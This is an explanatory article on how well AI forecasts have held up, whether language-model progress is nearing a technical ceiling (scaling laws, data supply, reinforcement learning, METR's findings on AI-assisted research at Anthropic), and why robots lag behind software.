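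The 65% figure averages the predictions by category so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 numerical predictions, doesn't dominate. A plain average of the predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%. Some of the increase may come from its having dropped expired predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of which was the SWE-Bench miss. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that AI was already speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario didn't reach until five months later. Progress can be behind the scenario on valuations and ahead of it on this measure. The research speedup matters most for judging whether an intelligence explosion is near, but it is also by far the hardest measure to observe from outside.

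Outsiders' scorecards can also be hard to interpret. The *AI 2027 tracker*, from April 2026, lists 53 predictions and counts 27 (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. It lists only four as "behind". The other 22 are "emerging" or can't be tested yet, and excluding them raises the figure to 87%. The annual State of AI Report has a simpler record of 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses for 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. Whether that is good depends on how bold the forecasts were, which these counts don't measure.

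### Driverless cars and humanoids

Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars, most of them by senior executives, as they stood in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025. By his count, none of those 18 has come true, and some are seven years late.

Newer promises have had mixed results. In October 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said its robotaxi fleet in Austin would grow from about 30 cars to 500 by the end of the year. In November he said it would double. He also wanted the service in six more cities by the end of 2025, but Tesla reached none of them. Cruise, the early leader, stopped running in 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian. Its owner, General Motors, shut it down in December 2024.

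Waymo, by contrast, has tended to keep its promises. It said it would open in two new cities in 2025 and did, then promised five more for 2026, and Brooks expected it to succeed. He also notes that Waymo pulled back from driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. So the failed promises in the chart may reflect which executives make bold public predictions as much as how fast driverless cars can improve.

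Air taxis were a more complete failure. A 2022 market report forecast $1.5 billion of revenue from them in 2025, and there was none.

The biggest promises about humanoids, such as having them in 10% of American households by 2030, are not due yet, but there is some early evidence. In 2019 a large car manufacturer and a humanoid company released a film of a robot getting out of a van and leaving a parcel at a front door. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) says that nobody has yet plausibly demonstrated a robot doing the whole job, let alone put one to work. In January Brooks also observed that in every in-person demonstration of humanoids handling objects, a person was operating the robot remotely.

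### Scoring a pessimist

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of dated predictions, and he has scored them every year since. In most, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" (NET) a given year. In a few he predicts it "by" a given year, and in some "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

A NET ("no earlier than") prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. Brooks said NET 2028 for a robot that can help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. If a company had started selling one in 2026, he would have been wrong. He is equally right if one arrives in 2029, in 2090 or never. A forecaster can therefore be far too hopeful about a technology and still score perfectly, as long as he is less hopeful than the industry.

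Two of Brooks's forecasts count as correct because they gave only the earliest likely date, though he now thinks both dates were too optimistic. He forecast the care robot for no earlier than 2028 and now thinks it is "much, much further away". He also predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027, which struck some people in 2018 as gloomy. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%, and he calls his own date "probably wildly optimistic".

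His "by" dates are a fairer test of whether he expects things too soon, and his record on them looks worse. In August 2026 he settled seven predictions early. Six were "no earlier than" (NET) predictions, and all six were correct. The seventh was that regular suborbital tourist flights would happen by 2026, and he marked himself too optimistic.

The most important technology that may have arrived earlier than Brooks predicted is a driverless taxi service in a major US city that picks people up and drops them off wherever they like. Brooks said this would happen no earlier than 2032. He admits that Waymo has a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", about eight years ahead of his date, but he doesn't count it because people help the cars. Customer agents take calls from passengers, remote staff direct cars that can't handle a situation, and gig workers shut doors that passengers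 left open.

Brooks has a point, because in 2018 "driverless" meant that no human would be needed at all, and helpers cost money. He says people believe the cars request help every few miles, though the companies don't publish the figure. Brooks, a regular Waymo customer, also complains that the cars often don't stop exactly where he wants.

But he has not been consistent. He also predicted that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and in August he decided to let Waymo-style services with remote helpers count for that prediction. That was generous, since it made the prediction easier to break, though it will almost certainly hold anyway. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 prediction, his only remaining reason to reject Waymo would be his complaint about stopping places. Waymo probably counts as having arrived if the question is whether a city's taxi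 drivers will lose their jobs, but not if the question is whether the cars can cope alone.

Brooks graded himself more leniently on language models. He predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling that prediction. They were the next big thing, but his own account of how they work makes clear that they are deep learning.

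Brooks was much closer than the executives on cars, and he publishes his reasoning every year. But he has mostly been right mainly in the sense that things did not happen before he said they might, which gives little support to any particular later date.

### Predictions about society

Forecasters have rarely said anything precise enough to score about how people will respond to AI. The few exceptions don't inspire confidence.

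The 421 people in the 2025 survey forecast that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The actual share was about 0.6%, up from roughly 0.4%. The AI Futures Project was also wrong about public attention, which it calls its biggest predictive error. It now thinks it picked a poor measure, since people plainly talk about AI more than they did a year ago.

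Companies' behaviour also surprised forecasters. Some in the 2025 survey gave low figures for Cybench because they thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores that might attract scrutiny, but the companies published them. Nobody could score another question, on whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for persuasion, because OpenAI removed the category.

Governments have mostly done less than forecast. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese state merges the country's AI projects and gives them priority for chips by mid-2026. The forecasters have not heard of this happening and say they probably would have. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in the essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would start a formal project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* treats this prediction as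 still open. Brooks expected a major city to bar human drivers from a whole district by 2031 to make room for driverless cars. So far he knows of no city that has considered this, except perhaps Singapore.

These forecasts all concern people worrying about AI, racing to develop it or accommodating it. Forecasts that people would stop it are even rarer. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders gave regulation its own probability in a ten-step estimate for 2043, but nobody can score that estimate yet.

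Many timelines don't make clear whether they allow for a deliberate slowdown. In August the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its supplementary materials had implied that its forecasts allowed for one, but the group "hadn't thought much about this", and some members had been assuming the opposite. The group now states explicitly that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown next year would not prove them wrong.

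### Too slow on benchmarks, too fast on machines?

A tempting summary of all this is that forecasters underestimate what AI can do on a test and overestimate how soon machines will be out in the world. The numbers behind it are small:

| Forecasts | Scored | Error | Who was forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI results, 2022 tournament | 4 | All too slow | Superforecasters and experts |
| AI benchmarks, 2025 survey | 5 | 2 too slow, 2 close, 1 too fast | Volunteers, many expecting powerful AI soon |
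| *AI 2027*, numbers for 2025 | 15 | Too fast overall | Its authors, who also did the grading |
| Climate technology, 2022 tournament | 2 | Both too fast | Superforecasters and experts |
| Self-driving cars, as of 2017 | 18 | All too fast | Mostly executives; Brooks did the grading |

All 18 promises erred in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 131,000 tries if the errors were independent. But the promises were all about one technology, and if it is hard to develop, all of them fail together. The tournament's four AI results likewise all depended on the same unexpected run of progress in language models. It may be better to treat each group as one observation.

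The groups of forecasters also had different incentives. Executives selling cars benefit from promising early dates, while tournament entrants had no such incentive. Only two comparisons avoid this problem, because in each the same exercise covered both kinds of question. Tournament forecasters expected slower progress than occurred in AI and faster progress than occurred in hydrogen and carbon capture. In the 2016 survey, researchers' forecasts were far too late for mathematics and too early for laundry. Both results fit the pattern, so it is probably real, but they cover only a handful of questions.

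The benchmark half also seems out of date. Forecasters in 2022 expected much slower progress than occurred, as did those who later announced that scaling had hit a wall. By 2025 the people paying closest attention were about right on average, and *AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast. It would be a mistake to shorten today's already short timelines further because earlier ones were too long.

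Physical technology can also surprise people by growing quickly. Brooks did not foresee the rise of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had launched 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. Adoption can also be faster than forecasters expect when it doesn't require deploying new machines. Respondents to the 2025 survey predicted only about half of AI companies' actual revenue. Aschenbrenner's forecast, however, was too high. He expected revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but *How did Leopold do* put the best figure that spring at $60 billion.

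For robots, then, the record is a reason to add years to a company's date, but we can't tell from it how many. It helps less in choosing between Kokotajlo and Erdil. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. The tournament found no link between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risks. Its next set of questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of that at 1%, and the experts put it at 9%.

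## Is general-purpose AI approaching a technical ceiling?

Language models inherently have diminishing returns, which researchers can describe with an equation. Most arguments that AI is about to hit a technical ceiling are based on the claim that developers can't push one part of that equation much further. Several of these arguments were right about that part but wrong that AI as a whole was about to hit a ceiling.

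### What ten times more data buys

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model goes through an enormous amount of text and learns by guessing each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining loss measures how bad the guesses are. For each token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and these values are averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect one would have a loss of 0.

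In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in compute, data and model size, a result that the podcast CoRecursive uses to explain why buying more chips worked so well. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted this version:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. A/N^a is the loss from the model being too small, and B/D^b is the loss from training it on too little text. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite text, since nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

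DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and read 1.4 trillion tokens. That makes the size term 0.083 and the data term 0.163, for a total loss of about 1.937. Keeping the model the same size and adding text gives:

| Tokens read | Data term | Predicted loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.163 | 1.937 | |
| 14 trillion | 0.086 | 1.859 | 0.078 |
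| 140 trillion | 0.045 | 1.818 | 0.041 |
| 1,400 trillion | 0.024 | 1.797 | 0.021 |

Using ten times as much data divides the data term by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. Each further step needs ten times as much text as the one before and brings about half the improvement. The first step raises the probability the model typically assigns to the right token from 14.4% to 15.6%.

The exact values are uncertain. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024) and got a higher floor, about 1.82. With their values, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by only 0.043.

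The formula's minimum loss is not a limit on ability. The formula doesn't predict what a model with a loss of 1.80 can do that a model with a loss of 1.86 can't. It also describes only one training recipe, and a better design or cleaner text changes the constants.

### Running out of text

Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI warned in 2022 that developers would probably use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision of their paper, *Will we run out of data?*, they estimated the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

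That is about 214 times as much text as Chinchilla was trained on. Using that amount in the formula reduces the data term to 0.036, so more human text could lower the loss by at most that much. If developers could improve models only by adding human text, they would be close to the limit.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data let a model reach the same test scores with a twelfth of the compute, while better designs let it do so with about a quarter (a 3.7-fold gain). Much of the improvement in data came from better ways of extracting and filtering text from web pages, as well as from collecting more pages.

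The role of data in AI progress could be evidence for or against a ceiling. If data drove most of the progress, a shortage of it should slow further gains, and Patel and Han say that pretraining progress will stall if AI-written text turns out to be a poor substitute. They didn't test whether it is, and they have no particular reason to expect that. Their models were also tiny, and they suspect that careful filtering matters less for big models because those have capacity to spare. Companies use synthetic text widely but have not published how much it helps, so the best outside evidence is whether the loss of the companies' models keeps falling.

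### The walls of 2024 and 2025

In late 2024 several news outlets reported that AI companies were getting disappointing results from larger pretraining runs. GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model released in February 2025, did little to change that impression. OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called it "a significant leap in intelligence", but many users were unimpressed, and some wanted the old model back.

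Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that each GPT had previously used about a hundred times more compute than the last, so GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ operations to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. A run of 10²⁷ operations would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and researchers had meanwhile found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

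The main one was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as maths problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. It taught models to reason at length before answering. Figures that Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published in December 2026 show how much this mattered. The scores are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. The table gives them as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

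| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well but differ by 22 points in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes most of that gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is much less capable.

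Reports of a wall in pretraining were right, at least about OpenAI, but AI kept improving despite predictions that it would stop. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet METR's estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete, as the newsletter Understanding AI reports them, rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. GPT-5 was supposedly a disappointment when it came out in August 2025, but it was the best model METR had tested up to then.

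### Is something essential missing?

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has argued for years that language models are a dead end because they write one token at a time and have no internal model of the world to plan with. One version of his argument is that errors compound. If each token has a 1% chance of taking an answer off course, and the model can't recover, a 100-token answer would be correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer almost never.

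The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that models can't recover from mistakes has held up poorly. Reasoning models write many thousands of tokens before answering, and they often backtrack after making a mistake. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to build a different kind of system, which may turn out better, but that wouldn't stop current models from improving.

The psychologist Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022 and has kept up the criticism since. By May 2026, METR's estimate of the length of task AI can complete had reached 16 hours, for Anthropic's Mythos. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model succeeds only half the time at this length, and he asks for the figures at 95% and 99%. This is a good objection to anyone who takes the estimate to mean "AI can do two days' work". At that success rate, a model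 given ten such tasks in a row, with nobody checking in between, would complete all ten about once in a thousand tries.

Marcus also thinks much of the recent gain came from attaching conventional software to the models, such as code interpreters and programs that verify answers, and he sees this as a vindication. He may be right, but a ceiling on language models alone hardly matters if companies can sell them with tools attached, and the forecasts in this debate are about what the whole system can do.

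### The price of reinforcement learning

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that models learn between a thousand and a million times less efficiently from reinforcement learning than from pretraining. This is because a model learns something from every token in pretraining, whereas in reinforcement learning it may generate thousands of tokens and then receive only a pass-or-fail result. That result carries at most one bit of information, and an average of about 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1% of the time.

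Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) estimates from OpenAI's charts that raising a score on a maths contest from about 20% to 80% took around 100 times more reasoning per question, or around 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Companies could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of their budgets, but once it costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase is expensive. Ord concludes that the gains of 2024 and 2025 were partly a one-time benefit of starting from such low spending.

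Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disagrees with Ord about long reasoning. A reader's comment on it suggests checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. If it does, each hour of work is getting more expensive. Ord may well be right about the returns, but his argument implies a slowdown unless developers find something else to scale, and OpenAI went back to pretraining in 2026.

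### OpenAI's loss curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss (which he calls log-perplexity) of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures it on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. Code is more predictable than prose, so the numbers can't be compared with Chinchilla's. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics one after another.

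*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two joined straight lines to the pretraining loss of the 13 published models, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

A ceiling should produce the opposite pattern. If compute grows by the same factor every year and the training recipe stays the same, the scaling formula implies that loss will fall by less each year. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68–0.70. Falling from 0.76 to that range would take five or six months at the new rate and around three years at the old one.

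The new rate may not last. The LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model behind the bend in the curve as two years of research arriving at once. The steep part of the curve would then reflect OpenAI catching up. In a footnote, OpenAI similarly credits most of the change to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to the newest models.

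One way to allow for this is to average over the whole period. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the 0.76 model in late 2026, loss fell by about 0.04 a year. At that pace, OpenAI would reach Pachocki's window in a year and a half to two years. This seems a more sensible central guess than extrapolating in a straight line from nine months of releases, though the pace is still faster than the trend people were calling a wall.

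There are also doubts about the measurement. Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, but reports that the sample of code is small. OpenAI changed how it cuts text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024. That could easily distort the flat part of the curve, but it doesn't explain a drop two years later.

It is more puzzling that general capability scores didn't change trend when the loss did. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use a long run of output tokens, so better prediction of single tokens need not produce a jump in ability. The 2026 loss figures are still strong evidence that pretraining has not reached its limit, but only moderate evidence that capability is accelerating.

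Nobody knows where the floor for loss is, either. Pachocki says that progress in loss will appear to slow as models approach it, and that small gains will then correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. This is a convenient belief for OpenAI because, if he is right, a flattening loss curve alone could never be evidence that AI had reached a ceiling.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic, found that the pace of progress there has roughly doubled. Its researchers worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed staff, and had data on training, compute and unreleased models. Scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Allowing for flaws in the index, METR estimates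 that the true speed-up is between 1.3 and 3 times.

The cause of the acceleration matters more here than its size. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Consistent with that, IT之家 cites Kaplan as saying that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI's help with research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

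METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, compute and data, and saw none that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This is direct evidence against a near-term ceiling, but its weight is hard to judge. Infobae reports that METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and has no confidence in the conclusion, and thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

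ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that redacting most of the key evidence makes METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing to competitors what drives the speed-up would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a reasonable motive, though it also suits a company about to sell shares. METR takes no payment for such work, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that AI companies give it free use of their models.

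Outsiders have offered a more ordinary explanation. In a November comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores on the public index also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement doubled only in late 2025. Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, and Anthropic may simply have got the benefits of reinforcement learning later. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits the points well too.

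Progress has not slowed on any of these readings, but they differ about what comes next. If AI is speeding up the research that improves AI, the acceleration could build on itself. If Anthropic has just had a one-time gain, its faster pace should level off, as OpenAI's did after 2024. METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist did not, which is a reason to favor METR's reading, but outsiders cannot check how strong that evidence was.

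### Two benchmarks that fell quickly

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March with the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which reported that people could solve every puzzle and the best models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The 30-point difference gives Marcus some support, since only the software around the model changed.

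The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do and measured how often their work was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the score of the company's Opus 5.5.

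Both tests were designed to measure things that models were bad at. Companies try to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks, so some of the rise probably reflects practice. That explanation is less plausible for the freelance projects, because they vary a lot and people have to judge the results.

### The best remaining case for a ceiling

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can score the answer, for example by checking a proof or running tests on code. Much valuable work can't be scored this way, and progress on it could stall while benchmark scores keep rising. In a study in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written software fixes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three measures when reasoning models arrived, but not on a fourth.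 The fourth measure allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on conditions like those.

According to Naam, AI's performance in real work inside OpenAI and Google falls further behind the forecasts every month. He partly blames benchmarks, which favour tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong. AI's effect on workers has also become difficult to measure directly. METR (2026) tried to repeat an experiment on software developers and got unreliable results, partly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Their absence probably made AI look less useful than it is.

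Experiments could also hold research back, because AI can propose them faster than anyone can run them. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive, yet AI has sped up the company's progress only about 1.7-fold. Both numbers would fit if AI made 45% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest, such as waiting for training runs, as slow as before. Even infinitely fast AI would then raise the speed-up only to 1.8-fold, because the other 55% would still take just as long.

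This is a real worry, but it rests on polls that METR treats as very weak evidence. If the true gain in productivity were threefold, the share of work that AI speeds up would be 62%, and the limit on the overall speedup would be about 2.6 times. That share isn't fixed, because AI can take over more of the work and find ways to learn the same thing from smaller experiments. The supply of chips for those experiments is a separate question.

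AI may be limited more by its ideas than by its speed. METR had six models try to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors' labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% they cut from the training time. With up to $10,000 each, the two best agents cut about 1% and 1.5%, and the older ones made no real improvement. AI was better value than people only on budgets of up to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought most of the agents' ideas were usable, but many weren't very original.

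The best reply is that AI research is unusually easy to score, since a computer can measure both pretraining loss and the time it takes to train a small model. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that an automated researcher could find many past improvements in training data by trial and error. Models could therefore stay mediocre at messy office work and still get good at making better models, which might then do that work better. The agents in METR's contest were also a generation or more behind the models of late 2026.

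The evidence as a whole suggests that AI is unlikely to hit a general ceiling within the next year or two. But it is quite plausible that AI will improve quickly on tasks whose results can be checked and much more slowly on others, which would be enough to make the forecasts with the shortest timelines wrong.

### What would count as evidence in 2027

OpenAI's next few models will help show whether the steep fall in loss was catching up. A loss of 0.70 by the middle of 2027 would mean it wasn't. If the loss is still around 0.74 at the end of the year, the old diminishing returns have probably returned, unless OpenAI has deliberately held back. Capability scores would also need to flatten before anyone could call this a ceiling on AI.

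A second acceleration at Anthropic, to three or four times the old rate, would count heavily against Nostalgebraist's explanation, which allows for only one doubling per company. If the rate stays at about double or drops back, that would be evidence against the idea that AI research is speeding itself up.

Messy work is the hardest test of the view that AI has no ceiling. If scores on the Remote Labor Index pass 80% and maintainers start accepting most AI-written fixes, the case for a limit that affects only some kinds of work will be much weaker. If the index stays near 50% while models keep winning at mathematics, Marcus and Naam will have been right about the work most employers care about. METR could rerun the speedrun contest with current models. An agent that beat people on a budget of $100,000 rather than $3,300 would be doing research that companies now pay people to do.

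## Why do robots lag behind software, and will they catch up?

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. This is known as Moravec's paradox, and the usual explanation is evolution. Our ancestors spent millions of years getting good at seeing, walking and grasping, so these skills feel effortless, while mathematics is recent and feels hard. The effort a task takes a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Programmers also can't write down the rules for seeing, walking or grasping, because nobody is conscious of how they do them.

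Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) attributes the paradox to a shortage of data. People write down much of what they think, but they rarely describe how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan. If the company is right, robots will catch up once someone collects enough of the right recordings.

Physical Intelligence tried its latest model on household challenges devised by Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, such as using a key, turning a sock inside out and making a peanut butter sandwich. The model needed under nine hours of new data for most of them. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, while a version with no earlier training on robot data never succeeded. Holson had expected the challenges to take years, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, but the company completed 11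 of the 15 within months.

### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated the shortage of robot data in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025). He calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to get through the text and images used to train a large model. A rough check gives a similar figure, since reading 15 trillion tokens day and night at 250 words (about 330 tokens) a minute would take about 86,000 years. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings and had taken a little under a year to collect. At that rate, robots would need about 100,000 years to have as much data as chatbots.

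Robot training data is scarce because it has to combine video with the robot's motor commands. It usually comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by remote control through the same task over and over. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't reliably extract precise finger movements from it. Goldberg would rather use conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then train better ones on the data they record at work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort packages. He has a stake in that approach, but he accepts that learning from data will win in the end.

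Companies have since collected far more by recording people instead of robots. The start-up Generalist described a 270,000-hour collection in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* in November 2025, and had over 500,000 hours by the following April. It collects the data with cheap devices that people wear while they work. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, collects video from phones and wearable cameras in a dataset called Index. Леви reports in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»* that Index grows by about 35 minutes every second.

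| Collection | What it records | Years of continuous recording |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known to Goldberg, August 2025 | Robots under remote control | About 1 |
| Generalist, November 2025 | People wearing devices | 31 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | People wearing devices | 57 |
| Figure's Index, September 2026 | Video of people | About 2,100 added per year |

Figure's rate is plausible, since each of its 86,000 weekly contributors would have to record only about four hours a week. At that rate, Index would reach 100,000 years of video in about 48 years, even without more contributors. But video contains no motor commands or forces, so how much of the gap this closes depends on how much a robot can learn from watching people.

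Robots can apparently learn a lot from human video. Figure first trained one of two versions of a model, Helix 2.5, on human video from Index, then trained both on identical examples of three chores. It tested them in 30 homes where it had collected no data. The version that started from scratch succeeded about 9% of the time, and the version trained on Index succeeded 56% of the time. Because everything else was the same, the difference is good evidence that human video helps. *HumanScale* (2026) also found that first-person video can work better than real robot data in the first stage of training.

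### How a robot turns a sentence into a movement

Most of the new systems are vision-language-action models. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, is a typical one. It builds on an existing model that handles pictures and text, which processes the camera images and an instruction. A smaller network uses the result and the current position of the robot's body to produce an "action chunk", a short sequence of movements. For an arm, these specify how far to shift and turn the hand from where it is now.

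The smaller network starts with random numbers and corrects them five times:

new movement = old movement + 0.2 × v

Here v is the network's estimate of the direction from the random numbers to a sensible movement, given the images, the instruction and the robot's position. Xiaomi's researchers train the network by mixing recorded movements with random noise and having it learn the direction back to the recording. The randomness is useful because there are often several good ways to do something. If half the people in the recordings reached around a vase on the left and half on the right, a network that learned the average would knock the vase over.

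Xiaomi trained the model on more than 100,000 hours of people using handheld grippers fitted with cameras. Another AI model labelled all of this data in about two weeks. Xiaomi then used about 10,000 more hours, mostly from real robots, to adapt the model to robot bodies and to the way people give orders. With an average of under ten hours of examples per task, it succeeded 75% of the time on four difficult tasks, compared with 40% for an older Physical Intelligence model.

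More data has kept helping so far. Xiaomi's researchers trained the model on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of a 20,000-hour sample, and it predicted unseen movements better with each increase. Making the model four times bigger helped less, so they consider data the main bottleneck. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), which used data from real robots instead, also found no sign of gains levelling off at 20,000 hours.

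Generalist fitted a formula to its own results:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the error in predicting the next movement, D is the number of recorded movements in the first stage of training, and D_c and α are constants for each kind of task. The formula has the same form as the data term for language models, so returns diminish in the same way. It doesn't include a minimum error, but there must be one, because people do the same job differently each time and no model could predict their movements perfectly.

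Generalist reports that its GEN-1 model succeeds 99% of the time on simple tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, after about an hour of robot data for each task. The previous model averaged 64%, and GEN-1 folds a box in 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. The company says not every task it tried reached 99%.

That hour is the best reply to Goldberg's arithmetic. A robot doesn't need as much data as a chatbot to do one useful job if general training has already taught it most of what it needs to know. The data gap matters much more for a robot meant to do everything.

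### Why walking came first

Figure's humanoids learned to balance without any of this data. The company's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 virtual environments at once. If each runs at normal speed, an hour of computing provides about 23 years of practice. The engineers randomly vary conditions such as friction and the robot's weight, so that a real floor falls within the range the controller has trained on.

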